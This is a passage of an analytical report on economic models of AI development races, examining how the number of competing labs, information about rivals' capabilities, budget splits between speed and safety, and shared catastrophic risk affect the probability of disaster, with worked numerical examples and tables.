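| Teams | No information | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 0% | 3.1% | 17.2% |
| 5 | 0% | 4.0% | 26.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 33.9% | 44.0% |
| 20 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 64.2% |

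Teams without any information take full precautions as long as there are no more than eight of them. When everything is public, each extra team raises the risk by shrinking the average gap between the two strongest teams. For n teams, that gap is µ/(n + 1), which falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.36 with ten. At this level of enmity, the leader needs a gap of 0.5 to be completely safe.

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row, the result that most surprised Armstrong and colleagues. They add that public information can be safer than private information when µ and enmity (e) are both low. Comparing their formulas shows more precisely that public information is always safer when µ < e < 1.

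### When a larger field is safer

The middle column, where teams know only their own capability, is the exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger. The risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to about 3 percent with three or four, then rises to 4.0 percent with five and 34 percent with ten. Armstrong and colleagues explain the fall by noting that only low-capability teams take risks, and that a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner.

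The risk later rises because adding teams also makes them less careful. A team cuts corners only if its capability is below en − e + 1, which is 1.5 for two teams, 3 for five and 5.5 for ten. A team with a capability of 1.5 takes full precautions against one rival. Against four rivals it accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster if it wins, and against nine, a 73 percent chance. The winner's average capability also rises, but more slowly, from 2.7 with two teams to 3.3 with five and 3.6 with ten. For the first few additions, the gain in the winner's average capability slightly outweighs the greater carelessness. With seven teams the threshold reaches 4, the top of the capability range, so practically every team cuts corners and the risk is already 12.5 percent.

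The exception can be large when ability matters a great deal. At µ = 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 0.75 percent to 0.04 percent. But this depends heavily on the teams not knowing one another's capabilities. If they did, adding the three teams would raise the risk from 4.9 percent to 11.7 percent.

Greater enmity raises the value of µ above which a third team lowers the risk, from about 2.7 when e = 0.5 to about 5.1 when e = 1. It seems doubtful that frontier AI laboratories differ in capability by several times what any of them could gain by abandoning safety. They also watch each other's releases closely. Both points make the exception a weak reason to welcome more competitors, and when µ is low, extra teams add danger in all three versions.

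The weakest assumption is probably that a careless loser does no harm. Suppose that every team in the private-information race switches on its system, with an independent chance of disaster, and keeps the precautions it chose when µ = 4. The probability of at least one disaster is then 34 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five, instead of 4.7 and 4.0 percent. These are again the author's figures, and they do not describe an equilibrium, since teams would choose differently if the losers' accidents counted. But they indicate that the larger field is safer because its weak and reckless teams never run their systems.

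In a two-state version of their model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well as the winner's. The winner's precautions get a weight between a half and one, and the loser's get the rest. When the loser's weight is higher, both states choose less safety, because each bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness. At maximum enmity and with no information, equal weights halve the safety each state chooses, unless both would otherwise be completely safe. They mention the space race as a case in which the loser's tests mattered. A US satellite test failed in December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union had won with Sputnik.

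### Luck and the size of the field

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this assumes far too much knowledge of how research will turn out. In their contest, a better score only improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. As m falls towards zero, the outcome becomes pure luck, and both states take full precautions because skipping them doesn't improve their odds. The original model is the limit as m grows without bound.

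This changes the conclusion about information. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a state that knows it is far behind or far ahead has less reason to gamble. Having no information is still at least as safe as having private information.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists on all sides were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what their money would buy, and they worked far more urgently. The example fits the model, but it can't show that decisiveness caused the urgency, because the war had changed much else by 1942.

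Their model has only two states, but the same contest can hold any number of teams. The following extension is the author's own. Take n teams that all know they are equally capable. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by εm(n − 1)/n², and as before it costs the team ε/n. Setting es·m(n − 1)/n² equal to 1/n gives

s = n/[em(n − 1)],

or full safety if that comes to more than 1.

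With e = 0.5 and m = 4, the risk is zero for two teams, 37.5 percent for five and 44.4 percent for ten, and it never passes 50 percent. But in all three versions of the original model, adding enough teams pushes the risk towards 100 percent whenever there is any enmity. The two models differ because the original puts a ceiling on capability. When there are many teams, they cluster just below that ceiling, and a tiny cut in safety can then move a team past many rivals. Under the kind of luck that Emery-Xu and colleagues assume, there is always some chance that one team gets far ahead, and having many teams does not have the same effect.

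A race with m = 4 is still very decisive, since a team that drops all its precautions gets odds of about 55 to 1 against any careful rival. The first few extra teams matter in this race, but the fiftieth hardly does, much as in the column of the first table where risk was proportional to effort. At m = 2 the odds are about 7 to 1, and the formula gives full safety for every n, so adding teams has no effect.

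### What one-shot models leave out

All of these calculations take the number of teams as given. In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) ask which teams would enter. In their model, each team tries to maximise its chance of winning without making an expected loss. Only the teams with the best combination of technology and cost invest anything, and if several tie for best, their total investment is the same however many there are. Naudé and Dimitri therefore expect no more than about half a dozen serious contenders, which they find reassuring, but Bova and colleagues point out that the model does not deal with safety.

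A race among half a dozen teams may still be dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, six teams with no information about capabilities would run a 67 percent risk at µ = 1 and e = 0.5. But the entry result suggests that the far ends of the tables, with ten or twenty teams, may be of little practical interest.

The risks in that model are also high because it assumes that a team without any precautions is certain to cause a disaster, an assumption unrelated to competition. In another of the author's extensions, a completely careless winner has only a 10 percent chance of causing one. With µ = 4, e = 0.5 and no information, two teams already drop every precaution, because each values the better odds of winning more than a small reduction in a modest risk. The probability of disaster is then 10 percent with either two teams or twenty, since the first two have no precautions left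 for extra teams to erode.

You can conclude only so much about risk from the number of teams. If the current rivals already neglect safety for fear of losing the race, keeping out a newcomer does little to reduce risk in a model where only the winner can cause an accident. It would still help if every team's accidents counted.

Armstrong and colleagues' model also leaves out time. They describe their equilibrium as the end of a ratchet, in which each team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, but they model only the end point, so a team can't see a rival slow down and slow down in return. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose a speed at every date, from a complete pause to full speed. In one equilibrium, both firms pause when they are level with each other, as long as they have not gone too far beyond a safety threshold. A one-shot model rules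 out this kind of restraint, so it may overstate the risk when there are few teams. With more teams, a pause would presumably be harder to keep because more firms could break it, but a two-firm model can't show how much harder.

Danger can also build up during a race. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the work into many rounds, and in each round a team either follows the safety rules or ignores them and moves faster. A team that follows the rules half the time runs half the disaster risk of one that always ignores them. Teams can change their behaviour during such a race, for example when one falls behind, whereas Armstrong and colleagues give each team one level of safety for the whole project.

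The effect of an extra team also depends on where it comes from. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a newcomer is one more draw from the same range of capabilities and takes nothing from the existing teams. Merging two teams only removes a draw. In practice, a merger would also pool people and computers, which might put the merged team further ahead and let it be more careful. A new laboratory often hires staff from existing ones and competes with them for chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies that situation. In its model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

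## How can risk rise when total spending does not?

A race can become more dangerous without an increase in total spending, because speed and safety draw on the same resources. An engineer can extend a system or test it, and the same chips can train a larger model or run safety experiments. Testing also delays a release, and a rival may release first. Competition can therefore lead a team to move resources from safety to speed while its budget stays the same. Total spending and the dissipation ratio then do not change.

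In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no budget and just drop precautions. Giving each team a budget to divide makes it possible to compare risk directly with spending.

### Dividing a fixed budget

The following example is the author's own. An industry has a total of 60 to spend on a technology worth V = 100 to the first firm to develop it. The n firms split this total equally, and each puts a fraction a of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of total speed spending. The winner succeeds safely with probability 1 − a, and with probability a there is a disaster and nobody gets the prize.

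If the speed shares of a firm's rivals add up to A, the firm can expect winnings of

V · a(1 − a)/(a + A).

It spends its whole budget either way, so only the split matters. A slightly larger speed share improves its odds of winning but makes a win less likely to be safe. The two effects balance when

(1 − 2a)(a + A) = a(1 − a).

Since the firms are identical, a + A = na in equilibrium. Dividing by a leaves n(1 − 2a) = 1 − a, which gives

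a = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The winner has the same speed share as everyone else, so this is also the probability of disaster.

| Firms | Budget of each | Speed share and risk | Total spent on speed | Total spent on safety | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 20.0 | 40.0 | 60 |
| 5 | 12 | 44% | 26.7 | 33.3 | 60 |
| 10 | 6 | 47% | 28.4 | 31.6 | 60 |

We can check the first row by considering a firm whose only rival puts a third of its budget into speed. If the firm does the same, its expected winnings are 33.3. They would fall to 32.1 if it put in a quarter, and to 32.7 if it put in two-fifths.

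The dissipation ratio is 0.6 in every row. If an economist could count only the spending on speed as effort, the ratio would rise from 0.20 to 0.28, which is at least the right direction. But the economist would need to know what each engineer and chip was doing, and a firm's published accounts are unlikely to show that.

Most of the added risk comes from the first few firms, and total risk never passes 50 percent. With very many rivals, a firm's own choice hardly affects the combined speed of the field, so it maximises a(1 − a) and splits its budget equally between speed and safety. The percentages are high because, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a firm that spends nothing on safety is certain to cause a disaster.

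The example understates the risk when many firms compete, in two ways. First, it counts only the winner's accidents. If every firm's project could independently cause a disaster, the firms would choose the same shares, but the risk would be 56 percent with two firms and 95 percent with five. Second, it assumes that a small firm gets as much safety from spending half its budget as a large firm gets from spending half of a much bigger one. If safety instead depended on the amount spent, and a firm needed the whole pool of 60 to be completely safe, the shares would again stay the same, but the risk would be 67 percent with two firms and 89 percent with five, because each firm would have to pay for its own safety work out of a smaller budget.

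### Racing for something with negative expected value

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the same trade-off for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In their model, speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival. When more firms share the industry's fixed pool, total speed rises, and so does the probability of doom once AGI arrives. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

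They find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

A variant of the fixed-budget example, again the author's own, shows how such a cutoff can arise. Suppose a disaster costs every firm D = 200, whoever causes it, and the contest is more decisive, with r = 2. A firm that raises its speed share slightly gains chances of winning at the rate 2(n − 1)/(n²a). Each such chance is worth (1 − a)V, because a rival's win would be just as likely to end in disaster. The cost is that its own win, which has probability 1/n, becomes less safe, with V + D at stake. Setting the two equal gives

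a = 2(n − 1)V/[2(n − 1)V + n(V + D)].

| Firms | Speed share and risk | Value of being the winner | Each firm expects if it races | It expects if it alone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.0% | 25.0 | −12.5 | −50.0 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0 | −50.0 | −66.7 |
| 5 | 34.8% | −4.3 | −56.5 | −69.6 |
| 10 | 37.5% | −12.5 | −68.8 | −75.0 |

The last two columns leave out the budget, which the firm spends in either case. The critical number here is four. With five firms, even the winner loses 4.3 on average across good and bad outcomes, but any firm that stopped racing would do worse because it would give up its chance at the prize and still be exposed to a rival's disaster.

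Some versions of the model have no such cutoff. With r = 1 and the same losses, the value of being the winner stays positive for any number of firms, because small leads matter less and firms spend more of their budgets on safety. A critical number in one model is therefore weak evidence about whether one exists for real laboratories, or where it would lie.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more resources per firm always bring the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether they raise or lower the probability of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since developers can do more safety work alongside their work on capability. Above the critical number, extra resources would presumably make doom more likely. The fixed-budget example can't reproduce this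 effect because only the shares matter in it, so doubling every budget changes nothing.

### When computing power gets cheaper

The effect of extra resources also depends on how hard it is to keep a more capable system safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let firms buy as much computing power as they like and divide it between performance and safety. A firm that uses Xₚ units for performance and Xₛ for safety gets

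performance: p = B · Xₚ^β

odds against causing a disaster: s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ).

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with computing power. The exponent θ stands for what AI researchers call the safety tax, the extra cost of making a system safe compared with an equally capable unsafe one. When θ is high, each gain in performance makes safety much more expensive.

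If a firm multiplies both kinds of computing power by c, its odds against a disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). For example, a firm with odds of 9 to 1 has a 10 percent risk of disaster. If α = β = 0.5 and the firm quadruples both inputs, its odds double when θ = 0 and the risk falls to about 5 percent. When θ = 2, its odds halve and the risk rises to 18 percent.

Jensen and colleagues found that the same threshold applies when identical firms compete. Cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β and less likely if θ is smaller. This result is well tested but not proven, because it comes from solving the model numerically for many parameter values.

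Firms in this model choose their total spending, so waste and risk can move in opposite directions. The author calculated an example with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, in which two firms each have a 10 percent risk of causing a disaster that would make them lose only the prize. Together they spend about 16 percent of the prize's value, and the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. If computing power then becomes about twenty times cheaper, their spending falls to 12 percent of the prize's value and the chance of a disaster rises to 31 percent. The firms buy far more computing power for less money, which makes their systems harder to make safe, and they don't add enough safety work to compensate.

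### Spending a safety gain on speed

Better safety techniques may not reduce risk, because a firm can respond to them by going faster. Drivers who feel protected by a seatbelt may likewise drive less carefully, a response known as risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents Trager and co-authors' model of this safety–performance trade-off. The announcement starts with a scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns it, yet several years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. In the model, companies use the breakthrough to build more capable systems than they would have dared to build without it.

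The fixed-budget example gives the same result with one change. Let c be the probability that a firm which puts everything into speed causes a disaster if it wins. So far c has been 1. In general the winner succeeds safely with probability 1 − ca, and the equilibrium condition becomes

ca = (n − 1)/(2n − 1).

The left side is the risk, so the risk doesn't depend on c. If a breakthrough halves c, firms double their speed shares and the risk stays the same. This holds until they have no safety spending left to cut.

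| Risk of an all-speed project (c) | Speed share, 2 firms | Risk, 2 firms | Speed share, 5 firms | Risk, 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 33% | 44% | 44% |
| 50% | 67% | 33% | 89% | 44% |
| 25% | 100% | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Total spending is 60 throughout. In the last two rows, the firms have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where more performance is impossible or far too expensive. Further safety gains then reduce the risk one for one. Oddly, a small safety improvement may therefore help most when firms are already reckless, because careful firms still have precautions to trade away for performance.

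In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which they describe as preliminary, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which safer technology can even raise the overall risk. Two states compete for a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. The model does not include spending. The scarce resource is time, and the loss comes from states deploying too early.

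In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of more than about 20 percent, the states can settle into an equilibrium where both wait while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. If the risk is below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version they have at every opportunity. By this report's calculation from their formulas, reducing the risk per attempt from 25 to 15 percent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to 16 percent. At 5 percent per attempt, the lowest value the example allows, the overall risk is still slightly above 5 percent.

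Modeling Cooperation considers such a net increase highly unlikely in practice, because in the Trager model it requires restrictive assumptions about how the safety improvement scales and how the competition is decided. The reversal in Stafford and colleagues' example is probably so large because their states have only a few versions to choose from, so a small change in risk can move them from waiting to full deployment. When firms can adjust gradually, as in the fixed-budget example, compensation cancels the safety gain without reversing it. The claim that competition can offset some or all of a safety improvement is therefore better supported than the stronger claim that the improvement raises risk overall.

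Stafford and colleagues also find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce overall risk when enmity is high. Bitter rivals already deploy their most powerful systems, so making those systems safer cannot lead them to deploy more powerful ones.

### The least cautious rival

The models so far assume that all the firms in a race want the same things. Polborn lets them differ in how much they value winning, and finds that the most reckless player's preferences determine how much restraint can last.

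In his model, only the loosest restrictions affect the risk. A player with tighter restrictions than a rival will therefore loosen them to the rival's level, because this improves its odds of winning without adding any danger. All players end up with the same restrictions, however much the players differ. Whether they stay there depends on the player that values winning most, because it has the most to gain from loosening its restrictions a little further.

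Polborn sets the loss from a catastrophe at 1 for everyone. Write π for the value that the keenest player puts on winning. If the risk rises in proportion to how far players loosen their restrictions, the lowest risk that an equilibrium can have is

(n − 1)rπ/[(n − 1)rπ + n(n + π)],

provided that this is less than the risk with no restrictions at all.

If two players both value winning at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and r = 3, the formula gives a risk of 0.7 percent. If one of them instead values winning at a tenth of the loss, the risk rises to 6.7 percent, the same as if both did, because the more careful player's preferences don't affect it. In a very decisive contest, with r = 30, the risk reaches 42 percent, even though the keener player would lose ten times as much in a catastrophe as it could win.

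The outcome may also be worse than the formula suggests. If a rival has already dropped every restriction, holding back doesn't make anyone safer, so complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium. Polborn leans towards the safer equilibrium because players have a common interest in coordinating on it, and because it is the only equilibrium when they move in turn.

A careful player cannot lower the risk here because the worst system sets the risk for everybody. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a careful firm still makes the race safer whenever it wins. This difference in how risk is determined may also help explain why Polborn's solo paper found that a third player reduces recklessness, while his later paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda finds that more firms make doom more likely. But the earlier model also differs in giving players no pool of resources to divide.

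### If safety work also helps a team win

All of these results assume that safety slows a team down, which is clearly wrong for some products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. They allow θ to be low or even negative for such cases. They also cite experiments in which helpful and harmless language models scaled similarly with size.

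Adding this to the original fixed-budget example makes a large difference. Suppose that each unit of safety spending moves a firm forward by b, compared with 1 for a unit of speed spending. A firm's progress is then a + b(1 − a), and the same steps as before give an equilibrium risk of

(a₀ − b)/(1 − b),

where a₀ is the old answer, (n − 1)/(2n − 1). If b is at least as large as a₀, the firms put everything into safety and the risk is zero. With b = 0.25, the risk falls from 33 to 11 percent for two firms, from 44 to 26 percent for five, and from 47 to 30 percent for ten. Once b reaches 0.5, the race is completely safe however many firms take part. Safety work therefore doesn't have to be as good for progress as speed work, only about half as good. Total spending is still 60 in every case, so the dissipation ratio misses this improvement just as it missed the danger.

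Some of the benefit may be lost if safety research makes more powerful systems possible. Companies that had reached the performance boundary would then have room to take more risk, though probably less than companies that were never near it. Modeling Cooperation notes that the Trager model leaves out this effect of safety research.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too soon, but that firms may also delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments. In that case, competition produces less deployment than would maximise the firms' joint profit. In the paper's model, a race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

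The hardest judgment is which safety work has a high b. Customers notice when a system is unreliable, so firms have a commercial reason to fix that with or without a race. Customers are much less likely to notice that a firm skipped a test for a rare and catastrophic failure. A maker of self-driving cars, for example, may need a good safety record to sell cars at all, but it can still gain an edge by letting the system drive on city streets as well as highways. A firm under pressure will presumably cut the precautions that do least for its product, and for those b may be close to zero even if safety work as a whole pays for itself.

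## Why does a shared catastrophe not stop the race?

A catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity would probably kill the people running the race too, but that gives them no reason to slow down without outside pressure if they believe the catastrophe will be just as likely whether or not they do. Private loss did restrain the players in the total-effort model, because each unit of effort that a player gave up made a catastrophe slightly less likely.

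### A loss that cancels out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model on that belief. Two players are close to artificial general intelligence, and the first to deploy it takes nearly the whole prize. Deployment costs C and has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, in which both players lose D. If the winner takes everything, the two possible outcomes for a player are worth

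deploying first: (1 − p)V − pD − C

letting the rival deploy first: −pD.

The term pD appears in both lines, so it cancels when the player compares them. Going first is better whenever (1 − p)V is greater than C, however severe the catastrophe (D) is. A higher probability of catastrophe (p) still matters a little, because it makes the prize less likely.

The next table uses the author's own numbers, with a prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe.

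| Loss to each player (D) | Deploying first | Letting the rival deploy | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | 0 |
| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | 0 |

Going first is always better than going second by 70, even in the last two rows, where the player expects to lose by going first. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". With D = 1,000, it runs from 12.5, above which going first beats going second, to 262.5, above which deployment is worth it on its own. With D = 10,000, it runs from 12.5 to about 2,500. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which players deploy against their own interest.

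Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a player that doesn't strike first survives. Waiting is then worth 0 instead of −pD, so the expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels when comparing the two choices. With the same numbers and D = 1,000, a first strike would need a prize of more than 262.5, and the required prize would rise with D.

The result can get worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player puts its own risk at 20 percent and its rival's at 25 percent. With D = 1,000, going first seems to reduce its expected loss by 50, a saving Tan calls the "saviour premium". This player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, and the more it feared a catastrophe, the more it would want to go first. Both players can reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about being more careful.

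The weak point of Tan's comparison is the last column of the table, which assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. This leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, which both players would much prefer. Tan defends the assumption as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with an earlier game by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players can still choose to cooperate and a large enough shared loss makes cooperation stable.

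The cancellation also needs restraint to have no effect on the risk at all. Suppose that holding back lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δ, perhaps because the rival might hold back too, or might use the extra time for testing. By the author's calculation, going first is then better only if

(1 − p)V − C > ΔD.

In the example, the left side is 70. If the loss is 10,000, a player should wait if waiting lowers the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. A player facing its own death has a very large D, so even a slight influence over the risk would justify waiting. Tan's argument is therefore strongest for players who are certain that a rival will do the same thing anyway, at the same time and just as dangerously.

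### Two firms that can see each other stop

Whether a firm's restraint lowers the risk depends on how its rivals respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he said "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask how far two such firms would go if each could see what the other was doing.

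In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. A disaster ends all profits and can happen only while a firm is pushing the frontier forward. Once both firms have stopped, no disaster can happen, and they keep earning profits from their existing technology.

A firm that is level with its rival compares how fast further progress raises its profits with how fast it adds to the risk of disaster. Another month of progress might raise profits by 3 percent and carry a 2 percent chance of disaster. As long as the percentage gain in profits is larger, the firm would continue even if its rival stopped. The upper bound on the frontier is the point where the two rates become equal. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and stops too, because continuing alone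 is no longer worth the risk. Since each firm knows this, neither has a reason to pass that point. The argument extends to more than two firms, because the last one still racing would stop, so the second-to-last can safely stop before it, and so on.

The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival never advanced. Under the paper's assumptions, a more advanced rival only strengthens a firm's incentive to advance, so the frontier always gets at least that far. The two bounds can be close together. In one of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product and use better technology to cut their costs. With a constant hazard, the example's numbers imply a risk of disaster between 22.5 and 25.5 percent.

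A simpler example, which is the author's own, connects this model to rent dissipation. Suppose the firms divide a fixed stream of profits, worth V in total, and each firm's share equals its share of all the technology that the firms have built. Progress costs nothing, and each unit of progress at the frontier adds a constant h to the cumulative hazard. When n firms are all at level t, a little more progress raises a firm's profits at the proportional rate

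1/t − 1/(nt) = (n − 1)/(nt).

At the upper bound this equals h, which gives

ht = (n − 1)/n.

The left side is the cumulative hazard, H, and the right side is the dissipation ratio of the simple Tullock contest, where two rivals together use up half the prize. Here the two rivals waste no resources but accumulate a hazard of 0.5, which converts to a 39 percent probability of disaster. The upper bound on that probability is 55 percent for five firms and never exceeds 63 percent for any number of firms.

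Suppose two firms both care mainly about the long run and have each reached a cumulative hazard of 0.5. If one goes on to 0.6 while the other stays at 0.5, its share of the profits rises from 50 to 54.5 percent, but it has only a 90.5 percent chance of surviving the extra step. Its expected share therefore falls to 49.4 percent, so it would rather stop. At 0.3, the same step of 0.1 would raise its expected share to 51.7 percent, so it would go on.

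Shares are undefined when nobody has built anything, so each firm needs a small head start, s, for the example to satisfy the paper's assumptions. This lowers the bound to (n − 1)/n − hs. If hs is 0.01, the upper bound on the risk for two firms is 38.7 percent. The lower bound is about 8 percent, but by the author's calculation a firm always gains by delaying its own stop until the upper bound, so both firms continue to that point. As a pair they gain nothing, since they divide the same profits at every level of technology, and they would do best never to start.

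Fear of death does help in this example. If a disaster also costs each of two firms D, the upper bound on cumulative hazard becomes

V/[2(V + 2D)].

The maximum risk falls from 39 percent to 15 percent when D equals V, and to 2.4 percent when D is ten times V. Unlike in Tan's model, the loss doesn't cancel, because a firm that stops at the upper bound makes its rival stop too.

### Slow news and distrust

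A firm that stops can rely on this response only if its rival finds out that it stopped. Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that the rival learns of a stop after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to the danger from its rival. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

How slow the news must be to sustain a race depends on the numbers. In an example calculated with the paper's formulas, a year of progress raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 50 percent and lowers its rival's at 25 percent, and firms discount the future at 30 percent a year. The hazard is 1 a year, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. Two firms that saw each other perfectly would stop at once, and racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than five years on average to arrive.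 Slow news alone therefore seems a poor explanation for a race that both sides believe is this deadly.

Shorter delays still do some harm. Each firm would rather stop second, since it can keep advancing until it hears that its rival has stopped. Both may therefore keep going for a while and push the frontier past the upper bound. Fudenberg and Koh prove that under certain conditions this overshoot shrinks towards zero as news travels faster.

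Distrust is a bigger problem. Suppose some firms would never stop, and nobody can tell in advance which ones they are. Trust here means the probability that a rival is a normal, profit-maximising firm. A firm that stops first is then betting that its rival is normal and that the news travels quickly. With the same numbers as before, the author's calculations give these thresholds.

| Average delay before a rival learns of a stop | Always race if trust is below | Worth stopping first if trust is above |
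|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 19% | 47% |
| 1 year | 25% | 29% |
| 1 month | 13% | 13% |

Between the two thresholds, firms can stop together, but they may also race forever because neither would stop first. Above the second threshold, two normal firms could still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows.

Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make a race more likely before it makes one less likely. Two firms with 22 percent trust can stop together if news takes two years. If it takes one year, they always race, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes a month, stopping first is worth the risk.

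These thresholds are low because the example is so dangerous. Firms need more trust to stop when the danger is moderate. If the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1, they need 30 percent trust even when news takes only a month.

This model also assumes that stopping ends the danger, which may be too optimistic. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variant in which a system stays dangerous for as long as it exists. A firm then bears the existing hazard whether or not it stops, so only the prospect of a higher hazard can keep it from continuing. A severe but constant hazard wouldn't stop the race, and firms that already face a high risk have less of a future to protect.

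### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, keeps this lasting danger but lets firms slow down and speed up again as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. In the paper's simplest version, there is no danger as long as the most advanced firm stays level with safety research or behind it, and a constant danger of disaster once it gets ahead. Firms can therefore pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

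Suppose again that progress at full speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent, and that safety moves at half of top speed. If both firms race, their profits grow at 25 percent a year. If both pace themselves to match safety, profits grow at 12.5 percent, so pacing lowers each firm's growth by 12.5 percentage points. Below a hazard of 12.5 percent a year, the firms would rather race, and pacing cannot last. A firm that paces itself while its rival races gives up 25 points of growth. Above a hazard of 25 percent a year, it would pace itself even then, so a race in which both firms always go at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

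Between 12.5 and 25 percent, either outcome is possible. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone if its rival is determined to race. Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 5 and 10 percent if it moves at 80 percent of top speed.

The worrying case is a moderate hazard. At 10 percent a year, the firms in the first example race even though this gives them a 63 percent chance of disaster within ten years. They race because their profits grow faster than the danger reduces the expected value of those profits, and because they discount the later years.

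Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Laboratories usually have more capable systems than they have released, so a rival may not notice that one has sped up until its next release. The paper finds that in the middle range, pacing can last only if this lag is short enough. In the first example, with a discount rate of 30 percent, the author calculates that the longest workable lag is about four and a half years at a hazard of 20 percent, fourteen months at 15 percent, and under three months at 13 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work.

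### Waiting for someone else to go first

A shared danger can also make firms wait too long. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms each decide whether to release a new system now or test it privately and perhaps release it later. An unsafe system causes an accident on release. The accident is survivable, the firm can withdraw the system, and everyone learns from it. The first firm to release a safe system keeps the larger share of the market.

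The author worked out two cases from the paper's formulas. A safe system earns a total of 100 in each of two periods, an accident costs the firms 400 in liability, and an early firm keeps three-quarters of the market if its rival follows. The firms' two systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is.

| Chance that the systems are unsafe | Share of unsafe systems that a private test catches | Both release early | Only one releases early | Both wait |
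|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 25 each | 31.3 for the early firm, 18.8 for the other | 28 each |
| 30% | 70% | 10 each | 2.5 for the early firm, 17.5 for the other | 4.4 each |

In the first case, both firms release early, although both would earn more by waiting for a good test. This is the race to the bottom that the other models describe. In the second case, the test is poor, so the firms would learn much more from a real release. Together they would earn 20 if one went first, compared with 8.8 if both waited. But the firm that went first would get only 2.5 of the 20, so both wait.

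This second case is an exception to the idea that competition always speeds firms up, but it fits ordinary accidents better than catastrophes, because a firm can't learn from a rival's trial if the trial kills everyone. The firms' delay is also a loss only when measured by their own profits. Choi and colleagues find that when the harm to society is large, society is generally better off if neither firm releases early.

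### What the laboratories did in 2026

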